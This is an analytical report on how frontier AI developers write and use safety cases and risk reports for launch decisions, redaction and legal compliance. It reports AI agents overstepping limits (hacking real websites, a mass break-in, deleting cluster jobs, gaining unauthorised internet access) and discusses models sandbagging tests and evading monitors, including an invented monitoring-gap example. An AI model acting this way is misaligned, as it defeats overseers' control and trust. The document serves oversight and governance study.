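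**Known misalignment (Claim 2).** Anthropic has seen its models misbehave but believes they did so to complete their tasks, not to pursue a hidden goal. It acknowledges that deliberate underperformance would be hard to detect, and it had not yet read the transcripts of a recent incident involving Mythos 5.

**Unknown misalignment (Claims 3 and 4).** Anthropic found no severe misalignment in earlier models and trained the new ones in similar ways. When its researchers deliberately trained a model to be broadly misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to spot. The company also tests its models' alignment before release and believes these tests work even if a model sometimes recognises them.

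The evidence is weaker for misalignment that appears only in certain situations, because testers may never create the situation that triggers it. thezvi objects that the trigger could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, in which case every test would miss the problem. For this kind of misalignment, Anthropic instead argues that current models aren't capable enough to complete all the steps a catastrophe would require.

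**Mitigation (Claims 5 and 6).** When the company can still reverse the harm, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make more than one attempt, that some attempts would happen in monitored settings, that the monitors would detect at least one, and that staff would then stop the problem. This can work even with weak monitoring. If monitors catch 10% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts is about 88%. But the chance is zero if the model can tell where the monitors are and acts only elsewhere.

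thezvi adds that Anthropic's staff already see and tolerate many small misbehaviours, so a dangerous attempt might not stand out. The company's record supports his doubts. Its models had unintended internet access during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents, which Anthropic discovered only when it searched old records after the events at OpenAI.

The argument depends most on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Anthropic needs this claim to treat a lack of warning signs as evidence of safety, although it isn't a term in the equation. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

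An example with invented numbers shows how much difference it makes. Suppose there is a 5% chance, before looking at the evidence, that a model is severely misaligned. If the model can't hide this well, there is a 10% chance that oversight finds nothing, and mitigations miss 20% of the harm. If it can, those figures are 95% and 90%. For simplicity, assume oversight never raises a false alarm about an aligned model. Now suppose oversight finds nothing.

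| How sure is the company of Claim 1? | Chance that the model is misaligned | Share of harm missed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.52% | 20% | 0.10% |
| 90% sure | 0.96% | 56% | 0.54% |

A 10% doubt about this one premise makes the risk about five times as high, because the same ability defeats both the tests and the mitigations. The factors in Anthropic's equation therefore don't fail independently. Two filters that miss the same things have the same problem, but here it affects a whole safety argument.

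Anthropic supports Claim 1 with tests in which models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing the right moments to act. But a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise such tests and fail them on purpose. Anthropic discusses the possibility that it has underestimated these abilities. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could underperform without being detected. This suggests that the premise that models lack such abilities will not hold for much longer at the frontier, even if it held for Anthropic's models in July.

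Anthropic concluded that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Its main reason was an evaluation in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested models with their normal safeguards removed and deliberately gave them internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, models took harmful action against real targets without being told to. According to rud.is, there were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model.

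The higher rating was sensible, but it doesn't follow from the equations. The incident is evidence about visible misbehaviour, so it should have affected Claim 2 first, and Anthropic could have said by how much once it had read the transcripts. There is also a simpler reason to rate the total risk "low": Anthropic rated the risk from engineered misalignment as low, not very low, and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

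Anthropic also changed its definition of the sabotage threat between the two editions. In February it included innocent mistakes in high-stakes work, but in August it excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes. The rating went up even though it now covers fewer kinds of failure.

Mistakes can do serious damage too. The August edition describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. No monitoring covered the agent, and staff found out only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

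### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI moved towards safety cases after the Hugging Face break-in of 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other.

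OpenAI's September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, apply the safety argument to the training run instead of the launch. They cover technical safeguards, operational practice and incident investigation.

The break-in shows why a safety case needs to cover operational practice as well as safeguards. OpenAI's product safeguards were not active in the test, which was a failure of operational practice. A safety case that described only the safeguards would have looked convincing but been wrong about this run. After such a failure, an investigation can show which claim in the safety case was false and whether other runs depend on it.

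A safety case for a training run might start by claiming that the model can't cause severe harm outside its test environment. The writer would support this by showing that the environment is isolated, that monitors cover every run with tools, and that someone can stop a run in time. After July, a reviewer would ask for evidence that the monitoring was on, not only that it existed.

OpenAI has good reason to doubt that a safety case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power. Aircraft engineers can draw on test results for parts that behave the same whether or not they are being tested. An AI developer has little experience with a new model, which may behave differently when it recognises a test.

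A less rigorous safety case can still be useful if it makes people write down their unstated assumptions. For example, if a developer writes "We don't need to monitor this run because the model isn't capable enough", a colleague can challenge the claim. But executives may mistakenly assume that the term "safety case" implies as much confidence as it does in aviation.

### Google DeepMind's safety cases

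Google DeepMind requires a safety case only when a model reaches a critical capability level. The case therefore has to justify accepting the risk of severe harm that remains after mitigations.

*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes an earlier rule that when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company's governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, review and approve the response plan. This involves senior reviewers before the model reaches the critical level, which is useful because a safety case takes time to write.

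The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on the capability assessment. If testers wrongly place a model below the threshold, nobody has to write the safety case that might have exposed the mistake. Anthropic's periodic reports avoid this problem for public models, because the company has to cover those models whether or not they have reached a threshold.

### Choosing between a periodic report and a report per model

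A periodic report suits risks that develop across models or the company. The contractors without classifiers, the unmonitored agent and the chance that one model might corrupt the next would be easy to miss in a report on a single launch. A periodic report also gives the staff who write it a regular reason to look for changes nobody has told them about.

Its main disadvantage is delay. Claude Opus 5 came out after the August report's coverage date, so the report already lacked a major public model when Anthropic published it. If the next edition came six months later, readers would by then be relying on a description of the company about seven months old. thezvi remarks that even the 30 days between the coverage date and publication now seem like a long time.

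An update between editions is required only if Anthropic considers a new model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Those models include ones covered only in a system card, so the point of comparison rises with each release. Ten successive small improvements might never require an update, even if the total improvement was large. Each system card would contain some analysis, but nobody would have to reassess whether the company-wide argument still holds.

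A separate report for each model is up to date at launch and answers the question executives are asking then. Developers can also test the exact version that customers will get. But this approach encourages them to treat everything else in the company as fixed, including monitoring, contractors' access and the other models that help test the new one.

Developers can get most of the benefits of both by keeping one company-wide argument with numbered claims and adding a short update for each new model, including models only staff will use. The update would review the claims the model might affect. For Anthropic's August argument, that would mean repeating the tests behind Claim 1 for every more capable model, however small the improvement, because many other claims depend on it.

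## Getting a launch decision from the reports

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the staff who test a model don't decide whether to launch it. They write for readers with more authority, less time and often less technical knowledge, and those readers' powers differ from company to company.

### From author to decision at OpenAI

When the SAG receives a capability report, OpenAI's framework lists three things it can do:

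- find that the model has crossed a threshold, and recommend that staff introduce and assess the matching safeguards if they haven't already;
- find that the model has not crossed a threshold, and recommend no further action;
- ask for a deep dive because the evidence is not good enough for a recommendation.

OpenAI describes the "not crossed" finding only for models whose automated tests stayed below their indicative thresholds. If a score is above its threshold, the SAG would normally have to choose between a "crossed" finding and a deep dive. But OpenAI doesn't say these are the only options, and it wants the SAG to judge all the evidence, so the SAG may have some room to decide otherwise. A writer who thinks a high score is misleading should explain why and propose a deep dive that would settle the question.

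If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also needs the safeguards report. The SAG considers how capable the model is, how severe the harm could be, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already pose. It can then recommend deployment, request more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions for the launch.

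This list does not include an outright "do not release". OpenAI also asks the SAG to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, so a conditional yes is more likely than a no. A writer can prepare for this by assessing each form of the launch separately. Suppose a company wants to release a new model both as a chatbot and as an agent that runs code for hours. The filters did well in chat, but nobody has tested them on the agent. If the safeguards report assesses the two separately, the SAG can recommend releasing the chatbot now and the agent after more tests, instead of having to accept or reject the whole launch.

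OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or their designee, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. It appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can also act without the SAG, so that the group can't "filibuster".

This last rule is useful in an emergency, because the chief executive should be able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous without waiting for a meeting. But the rule also lets leadership release a model without the SAG's advice, which is much harder to justify. OpenAI could limit the rule to decisions that make a launch more cautious. OpenAI also has a fast-track procedure for urgent risks, so the SAG can act quickly when it needs to.

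The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt the release of a model. The committee can use this power only if it hears about a problem before the launch. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility" into the process but doesn't say that the committee must see each report before a release.

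OpenAI's 2023 framework promised a monthly report to the SAG, leadership and the board, but version 2 does not. A regular report gives directors a reason to ask questions when no launch is near. Not For Private Gain says the trouble behind the Hugging Face break-in began two months earlier, when models in training learned to exploit their environment. Under the 2023 schedule, the board would have received about two reports in that time. Those reports would have helped only if the testers had noticed the problem and recognised its importance.

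### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report and make development and deployment decisions based on it. They see the internal feedback on the report and any feedback from outside experts. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust then receive the report, the decisions and the internal feedback.

Attaching the feedback is one of the best features of Anthropic's procedure, because directors can see which objections the executives knew about when they approved the report. But the board and the trust receive all this after the decision, unless the decision depends heavily on a comparison with competitors' risks. Anthropic also doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree.

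Anthropic's risk reports are periodic, so many launches fall between editions. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments, so for these launches the officer has to judge whether the latest report still applies to the new model.

At Google DeepMind, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the residual risk of a model at a tracked or critical level is acceptable. For risks from misalignment and automated AI research, it must decide before high-risk internal use as well as before release. If staff later change a safety case materially, the safety case goes back to the reviewers.

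Google DeepMind's earlier rules mentioned the AGI Safety Council, but the only paragraph on governance in its April 2026 framework names no council, committee or executive. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and says that the company has clearly assigned responsibilities. An outsider can't tell whether the reviewers are independent of the people who want to launch the model.

Google DeepMind doesn't require this review for a model that testers place below every level. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews the capability report even when the scores are low, so OpenAI has at least one more chance to notice a bad test.

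### Who receives what

Employees outside the testing team are important readers because they may know things that the report's writers don't. For example, an engineer may know that a monitoring system was switched off during the period a report covers. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, but they have to know that these exist, and OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information.

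Anthropic goes further by giving the full risk report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. Staff can anonymously report suspected violations of the policy, and the board gets a quarterly update on these complaints. If a complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

| Reader | What they receive | When | What they can do |
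|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAG | Capability report, safeguards report and other relevant material | Before a covered deployment, and during development if a model may be dangerous | Make findings, request more evidence, recommend conditions |
| OpenAI's leadership | The SAG's recommendation and reasons | After the SAG's review, unless leadership acts without it | Approve or reject the recommendation, accept residual risk |
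| OpenAI's board and its safety committee | Insight into the process, and reports on request | No fixed schedule | Review a decision; the board can reverse it |
| OpenAI's employees | A summary | On request | Raise concerns about violations |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk report with feedback | Every three to six months, before publication | Approve the report, decide on deployment and development |
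| Anthropic's board and trust | The same report, the internal feedback and the decision | Promptly after approval | Approve the report if competitors' risks play a major role; the trust can also request an outside review |
| Anthropic's employees | Full or minimally redacted risk report | No fixed deadline | Report violations, object to misleading redactions |
| Google DeepMind's governance function | Residual risk assessment, and a safety case at a critical level | Before an external release or high-risk internal use | Accept or reject the residual risk |
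| The public | System card or redacted report | Usually at or after launch | Criticise the decision, but not make it |

For models sold in the European Union, OpenAI also has to inform the board of its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives that board oversight of systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. This could matter if the Irish directors have legal duties that the parent company's executives don't.

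### Making a report usable

A technically excellent report can still be useless for a decision. If the recommendation is on page 60, a busy executive may ask a colleague for a verbal summary instead of reading it, and the caveats may get lost. The recommendation and its conditions should therefore come first. At OpenAI, this applies most to the SAG's advice to leadership, but the two reports can also start with the finding that the evidence appears to support.

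Reviewers who read a confident conclusion first may read the rest less critically. Putting the strongest objection on the same page as the conclusion helps prevent this.

**Recorded dissent.** The SAG's chair can settle a disagreement, so leadership may receive one recommendation from a group that was almost evenly split. OpenAI documents the SAG's decision and reasoning but doesn't explicitly require a record of who disagreed. A note of the dissent should include the reason as well as the number of people, because leadership can't tell from "one member disagreed" whether the objection was about minor wording or a broken test.

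OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. A launch recommendation should also name any test still running that could reverse it, so that leadership can decide whether to wait. There is little reason to delay the launch for a test if no plausible result would change the recommendation.

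For the invented chatbot and agent, the first page might read:

"We recommend releasing the chatbot but not the agent. Two of 400 attacks got past the chatbot's filters. We have not tested the filters on the agent, and doing so would take 12 days. One of our five reviewers opposes both releases because the red-teamers had only three days. We would withdraw our recommendation if someone found a jailbreak that works on most cybersecurity questions."

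A chief executive can still release the agent, but the record will show that nobody had tested its filters. If something goes wrong, the company can work out whether the testers missed the danger or leadership accepted it.

The SAG can realistically request a deep dive only if the capability report arrives early. Suppose a deep dive takes 21 days, roughly the length of the further evaluations of Astra. If the SAG receives the report seven days before the planned launch, requesting a deep dive would delay the launch by at least two weeks, and the company may already have told customers the date. If the report arrives 30 days before the launch, the SAG has nine days left after the deep dive to discuss the results. OpenAI's framework doesn't set a minimum period for the SAG's review, so the report's author should ask for the launch date at the start and work backwards from it.

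### What is known about real decisions

Almost no internal reports or records of SAG meetings are public, so most of the evidence on how reports influence decisions comes from the companies. Because they have an interest in showing that their procedures work, outsiders are more likely to hear that a test stopped a launch than that leadership overruled the testers.

The clearest example of a developer holding back a model is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relayed that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI itself cited the decision in its account of how it manages risk.

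The problem was the model's behaviour, not its capability. OpenAI had already designated the previous Astra model Critical in cybersecurity and released it, so a high capability level alone did not prevent a launch. But a model that exceeds its authorisation undermines the claim that it follows instructions, which is one of the arguments OpenAI can use in a safeguards report. If the SAG reviewed the case, it could have found the safeguards insufficient and proposed more training or a restricted release.

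Shelving a flagship model is expensive, so it is better evidence that OpenAI takes tests seriously than a promise to do so, but it doesn't show how much the reports influenced the decision. OpenAI has not published the SAG's recommendation, the number of tests, or the result that would have been good enough. The decision also became public only eight days after another serious incident on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a flaw in the network settings and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November account, says OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. This incident may have made leadership more cautious, whatever the written report on GPT-6.1 Astra recommended.

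Two of OpenAI's longest known pauses in 2026, the 11 days in September and the two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, followed incidents. A report can prevent an incident only if someone is willing to act on a predicted danger, which is harder than reacting after the fact.

**Decisions before launch.** OpenAI now makes more of its decisions before a launch is near, through the stage-by-stage safety reviews in its November account.

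| Stage | What the model can reach | What the review has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sandbox without live internet access | Whether employees may use the model |
| Internal use | More of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems | Whether customers may use the model |
| External use | Customers and their systems | Whether the safeguards still work at scale |

The table's last entry is an inference from the account's emphasis on misuse and misalignment at scale, since there is no further stage to approve. IT之家 reports that OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring once employees use a model. A report that supports the move out of the sandbox therefore needs evidence on all three, not just evidence that the sandbox worked.

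OpenAI writes that staff may review the resulting determinations with the SAG. This is weaker than the 2025 framework, under which every capability report on a covered model goes to the SAG. The reason may be practical, since a company with many experimental models would overload a small group of senior staff by sending them every decision. But OpenAI should then say which decisions must go to the SAG and who makes the others.

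*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November that connects some of its paperwork to the computers that run its research. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitoring system or a person orders a stop, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests from these jobs are refused.

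This makes a decision much easier to enforce, because a researcher can't simply ignore it. But the 35 seconds start when the order arrives, and people or monitors may take much longer to notice a problem, so OpenAI's target of alerting staff within 30 minutes is the more important limit. An approved safety case can also be wrong, and Raj doesn't report who approves the cases or whether anyone rechecks them when a job changes.

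**The dispute over the Preparedness team.** The Financial Times reported that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the claim for The Next Web without asking OpenAI for comment, and added the company's response a day later. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. OpenAI says its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

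Both sides say that senior staff are responsible for separate subjects, but they disagree about whether this is still one team. For the reports, it matters more who puts the findings together. Constantin writes that no single team now has the whole picture, while OpenAI can point out that all the research leaders have the same boss.

Some dangers arise from a combination of capabilities. According to OpenAI's framework, a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could bypass sandboxes and monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. A cybersecurity expert might consider the hacking results manageable, and a colleague might say the same about autonomy, without either assessing the two together. The capability report should therefore have one named author responsible for the overall finding, a job that OpenAI's public framework doesn't assign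 to anyone.

**Testing time.** When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, The Decoder cited recent reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, whom The Decoder calls OpenAI's chief of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

Automation helps with tests that a computer can score, because a company can run a thousand questions overnight and repeat them for every new version. It helps less with work that needs people, such as finding new jailbreaks, reading long transcripts or watching novices in a laboratory. Shorter testing weakens negative findings most, so if testers find nothing in three days, the SAG needs to know they had only three days.

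The weeks of further work on Astra show that testing has not always been brief since then. OpenAI could help settle the debate by giving the start date, end date and approximate staff hours for each major test in its capability reports. Readers could then see whether automation had freed staff to run harder tests or mainly brought the launch forward.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state still has to prove these allegations. If the case leads to the disclosure of internal documents, the public could see directly for the first time what the testers recommended and how leadership responded.

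## Preparing the versions for the public and for regulators

The public sees only what a developer has edited for publication, unless a court orders the developer to hand over its internal reports. Authorities in the European Union and California receive other versions, based on legal definitions of harm that differ from the developer's own. The staff who prepare these versions have to remove dangerous or confidential material without misleading readers about the risk.

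### What each developer promises to publish

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish its results for major deployments, including the scope of the testing, the evaluations in each tracked category, the reasons for deploying and any other decisive context. If a model has reached the High threshold, OpenAI also describes its safeguards. All of this may be "redacted or summarized where necessary", for example to protect safety or intellectual property. OpenAI doesn't promise to mark where it has removed material, and a summary doesn't show what was left out.

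Anthropic's policy commits it to disclosing every redaction in the public versions of its risk reports. Anthropic also aims to give a brief reason for each, though it warns that many reasons will be "very high-level". Readers can therefore count the redactions, but the policy hardly restricts what Anthropic may remove, because the reasons "include but are not limited to" legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy.

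Google DeepMind's framework reports contain more than the summaries in its model cards, but they are still edited documents. The Gemini 3 Pro report, for example, left out the value of the alert threshold for AI research.

### What readers lose with each kind of redaction

Developers can most easily justify withholding hazardous detail. A working jailbreak would help attackers, and later models could learn the answers to published test questions during training. But without this material, readers can't check whether the questions were hard enough or whether the threat model missed an easier route to harm. For example, Anthropic kept the details of its ASL-3 threat models internal, so outsiders couldn't judge how much it mattered that Anthropic had excluded threats where attackers need only brief help.

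Developers also withhold details of weaknesses in their own defences. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its monitoring doesn't reach all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. According to rud.is, Anthropic describes the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A future model trained on those details could learn how to avoid the monitors. The decision is reasonable but still leaves a gap in transparency, according to rud.is. Without the details, readers can't tell how easily a misaligned model could find the weaknesses.

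A developer can keep such holes secret and still publish figures on how well the monitoring works. In February, Anthropic reported that an AI supervisor produced about 10,000 flags a week on its employees' coding sessions. Other models filtered out common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts, or one for every 500 flags. That ratio is of little use to an attacker, but it shows readers how much the company relies on AI to check AI.

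Legal duties that can limit disclosure include export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with other organisations. They most affect reporting on nuclear risks. OpenAI writes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. If a government tests a model for nuclear risks, outsiders may not learn the questions or the results. The developer can often still disclose that the test took place, its date and the model version tested.

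Readers usually lose less information from redactions made for privacy than from those made for other reasons. A report can give the number of red-teamers and their qualifications without naming them. Privacy is harder to protect in small groups, because a breakdown of a staff survey by team and seniority could identify individuals.

Withholding trade secrets can prevent the public from checking a premise of the safety argument. When Anthropic assessed the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, it argued that dangerous goals were very unlikely, partly because the model's training and capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.5. Anthropic privately told METR how the scale and training had changed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) combined this information with METR's own very uncertain measurements and concluded that the changes were too large for the older model's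 behaviour to provide strong assurance about the new one. Readers of the public version had only Anthropic's word that the two models were similar.

### The five redacted passages

Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its *Sabotage Risk Report* and marked each with a footnote. It said it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive or proprietary information to a degree that the public benefit did not justify. METR saw the report with and without the redactions, so there is independent evidence of what the public missed.

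Anthropic labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the first four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and would have added "operational security" to the public safety label. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little harm. The redacted information did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

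The marked redactions were therefore mostly harmless. But Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions in private, and METR did not review whether the report should have included this information. Some of it affected METR's assessment:

- Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. The scan failed on 4% of the training environments. Staff did a basic check of these by hand, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty.
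- Anthropic had tested the model on SHADE-Arena, where a model tries to complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The experiments had methodological problems, and the model probably performs worse than Anthropic reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at such tasks, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

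Readers can tell from redaction marks where a developer has cut something from a report, but not what it never included. thezvi acknowledges this problem by making his mostly favourable verdict on the August report conditional on Anthropic "not silently omitting the worst of it".

Anthropic also redacted parts of its company-wide risk report of February 2026. It removed an entire appendix, including the title, and part of its description of the two-person rule for access to model weights, citing public safety for both. The missing appendix comes just before the one on the security of model weights, so it may cover a related subject, but readers can't tell. A one-line description would have helped them work out which of the report's conclusions depend on it.

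METR's review of the section on automated research shows how a summary can mislead even when nothing is redacted. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees and reported that none believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Five had initially answered differently, as Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, and the company then followed up with them. METR learned privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic could have prevented the error by printing a table of the answers before and after the follow-up, without revealing any secrets.

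Anthropic's policy required it to mark each redaction in the August edition too. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links to that edition as a file named "Redacted Risk Report". In the passage on monitoring, the company says what kind of information is missing and why, which is much more useful than a blank appendix.

For its pilot report in 2025, Anthropic asked its internal stress-testing team and METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic extended this request to every reviewer who sees the redacted text. At the start of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that, except where noted, the companies had no additional redacted information that was important to its conclusions. Developers should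 ask their reviewers for a similar statement so that readers know whether the missing material matters.

Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" if someone who reads only the public version can't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. That is a good standard, but it has little effect so far. Anthropic must have outsiders review the full version of a significantly redacted report only if the report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review. The company has not found that any of its models has reached that threshold.

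### Editing a passage for publication

The editor should keep whatever readers need to judge the size of a problem and remove only what would help someone exploit it. Suppose an internal report contains this invented passage:

"The monitor doesn't cover jobs that run on the old scheduler. These made up 12% of agent jobs in June. Anyone with ordinary access can move a job there by changing one setting."

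A careless editor might replace it with "Our monitoring covers the large majority of agent jobs." This is true, but readers would probably assume that the remaining jobs were missed at random and that nobody could choose to avoid the monitor. A better version would be:

"Our monitoring missed 12% of agent jobs in June. A person or model with ordinary access could deliberately avoid it. We have withheld the method for security reasons and have not yet fixed the problem."

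The company can test the edited report by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the original to rate the risk. If that colleague rates it lower than people who read the full version did, the editing has changed the meaning. The company should then restore some detail or state openly that the public evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion.

The public version also needs a date and a list of changes. METR reviewed versions of the sabotage report from 11 February and 3 March. When METR published both reviews, it still expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version. A reader who compared the March review with the public text could easily have thought METR had overlooked a problem.

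### Reports owed to authorities

Until 2025, most of these publications depended on voluntary promises. The table lists the main documents that developers of the most capable models must now produce under the EU's code of practice and two US state laws.

| Document | What the developer must write | Who receives it | When | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | A description of the model, its risk assessment and mitigations, and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | By the time the model enters the EU market, with later updates | The full report; the public gets a summary at most |
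| California transparency report | Basic facts and intended uses; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators | The public | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break another law |
| California internal-use summary | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule set by the developer | The summary, which is exempt from public-records requests |
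| New York reports under the RAISE Act | Broadly similar safety frameworks and model reports, plus reports of safety incidents | The public and the state | From 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Similar kinds of sensitive information |

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A provider can sign the code of practice to show that it complies. The code lets signatories redact the Model Report they send to the AI Office only where national security law requires it.

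Signatories must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This may be the most useful requirement in the code, because officials can read what the model wrote instead of relying on a score. Five samples can reveal a broken test or a model that keeps refusing, but are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1% of cases, there is about a 95% chance that none of the five samples will show it.

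The code requires a public summary only if one is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The AI Office can therefore know much more than the public about a model that millions of people use. It also has to find problems without help from most of the outside researchers who would examine a public report.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have used, or started to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The requirements for large developers begin at $500 million in annual revenue. A developer that redacts a published document must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

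The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Editors of a public version therefore have a legal reason to be careful with phrases like "the large majority". A large developer must also follow the safety framework it publishes. OpenAI's dispute with a watchdog over GPT-5.3-Codex, described above, is about this duty.

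Developers could use the internal-use summaries to warn officials about models that customers can't use yet, but they can summarise only the assessments they have made. Before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a quarterly summary might have repeated OpenAI's underestimate of the model involved. The summaries would be more useful if they also listed the internal uses that the developer had not assessed.

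New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows California's law, so a developer can probably reuse much of what it writes for California. The main difference is that New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, while California normally allows 15 days. A company that operates in both states will need to investigate quickly enough to meet New York's deadline.

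### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI and Anthropic keep legal compliance separate from their own safety rules. Anthropic addresses legal requirements in separate compliance frameworks because its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense rather than a statutory one. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's requirement for a published framework. For the EU, the same document is only the public summary of a fuller safety and security framework.

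In the legal version, OpenAI must consider smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework covers. The legal definition includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that killed 60 people would count only under the legal definition. A writer can't copy "no severe risk" from an internal report into a legal one without checking the smaller harms separately.

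The categories are different too. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the four categories in the Frontier Governance Framework are "harmful manipulation", cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. OpenAI has set no levels for manipulation, which it considers better suited to monitoring after release than to tests beforehand.

For the other three categories, OpenAI uses three tiers. The table shows how they compare with its internal levels.

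| Category | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help similar to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | Removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks | Almost the same wording as Critical |
| CBRN | Little advantage over search engines, or minor help for experts | Almost the same wording as High in biology and chemistry | Almost the same wording as Critical in biology and chemistry |
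| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks but falls short of experts; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Works at about the level of an expert and reliably evades detection, including monitoring of its reasoning | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |

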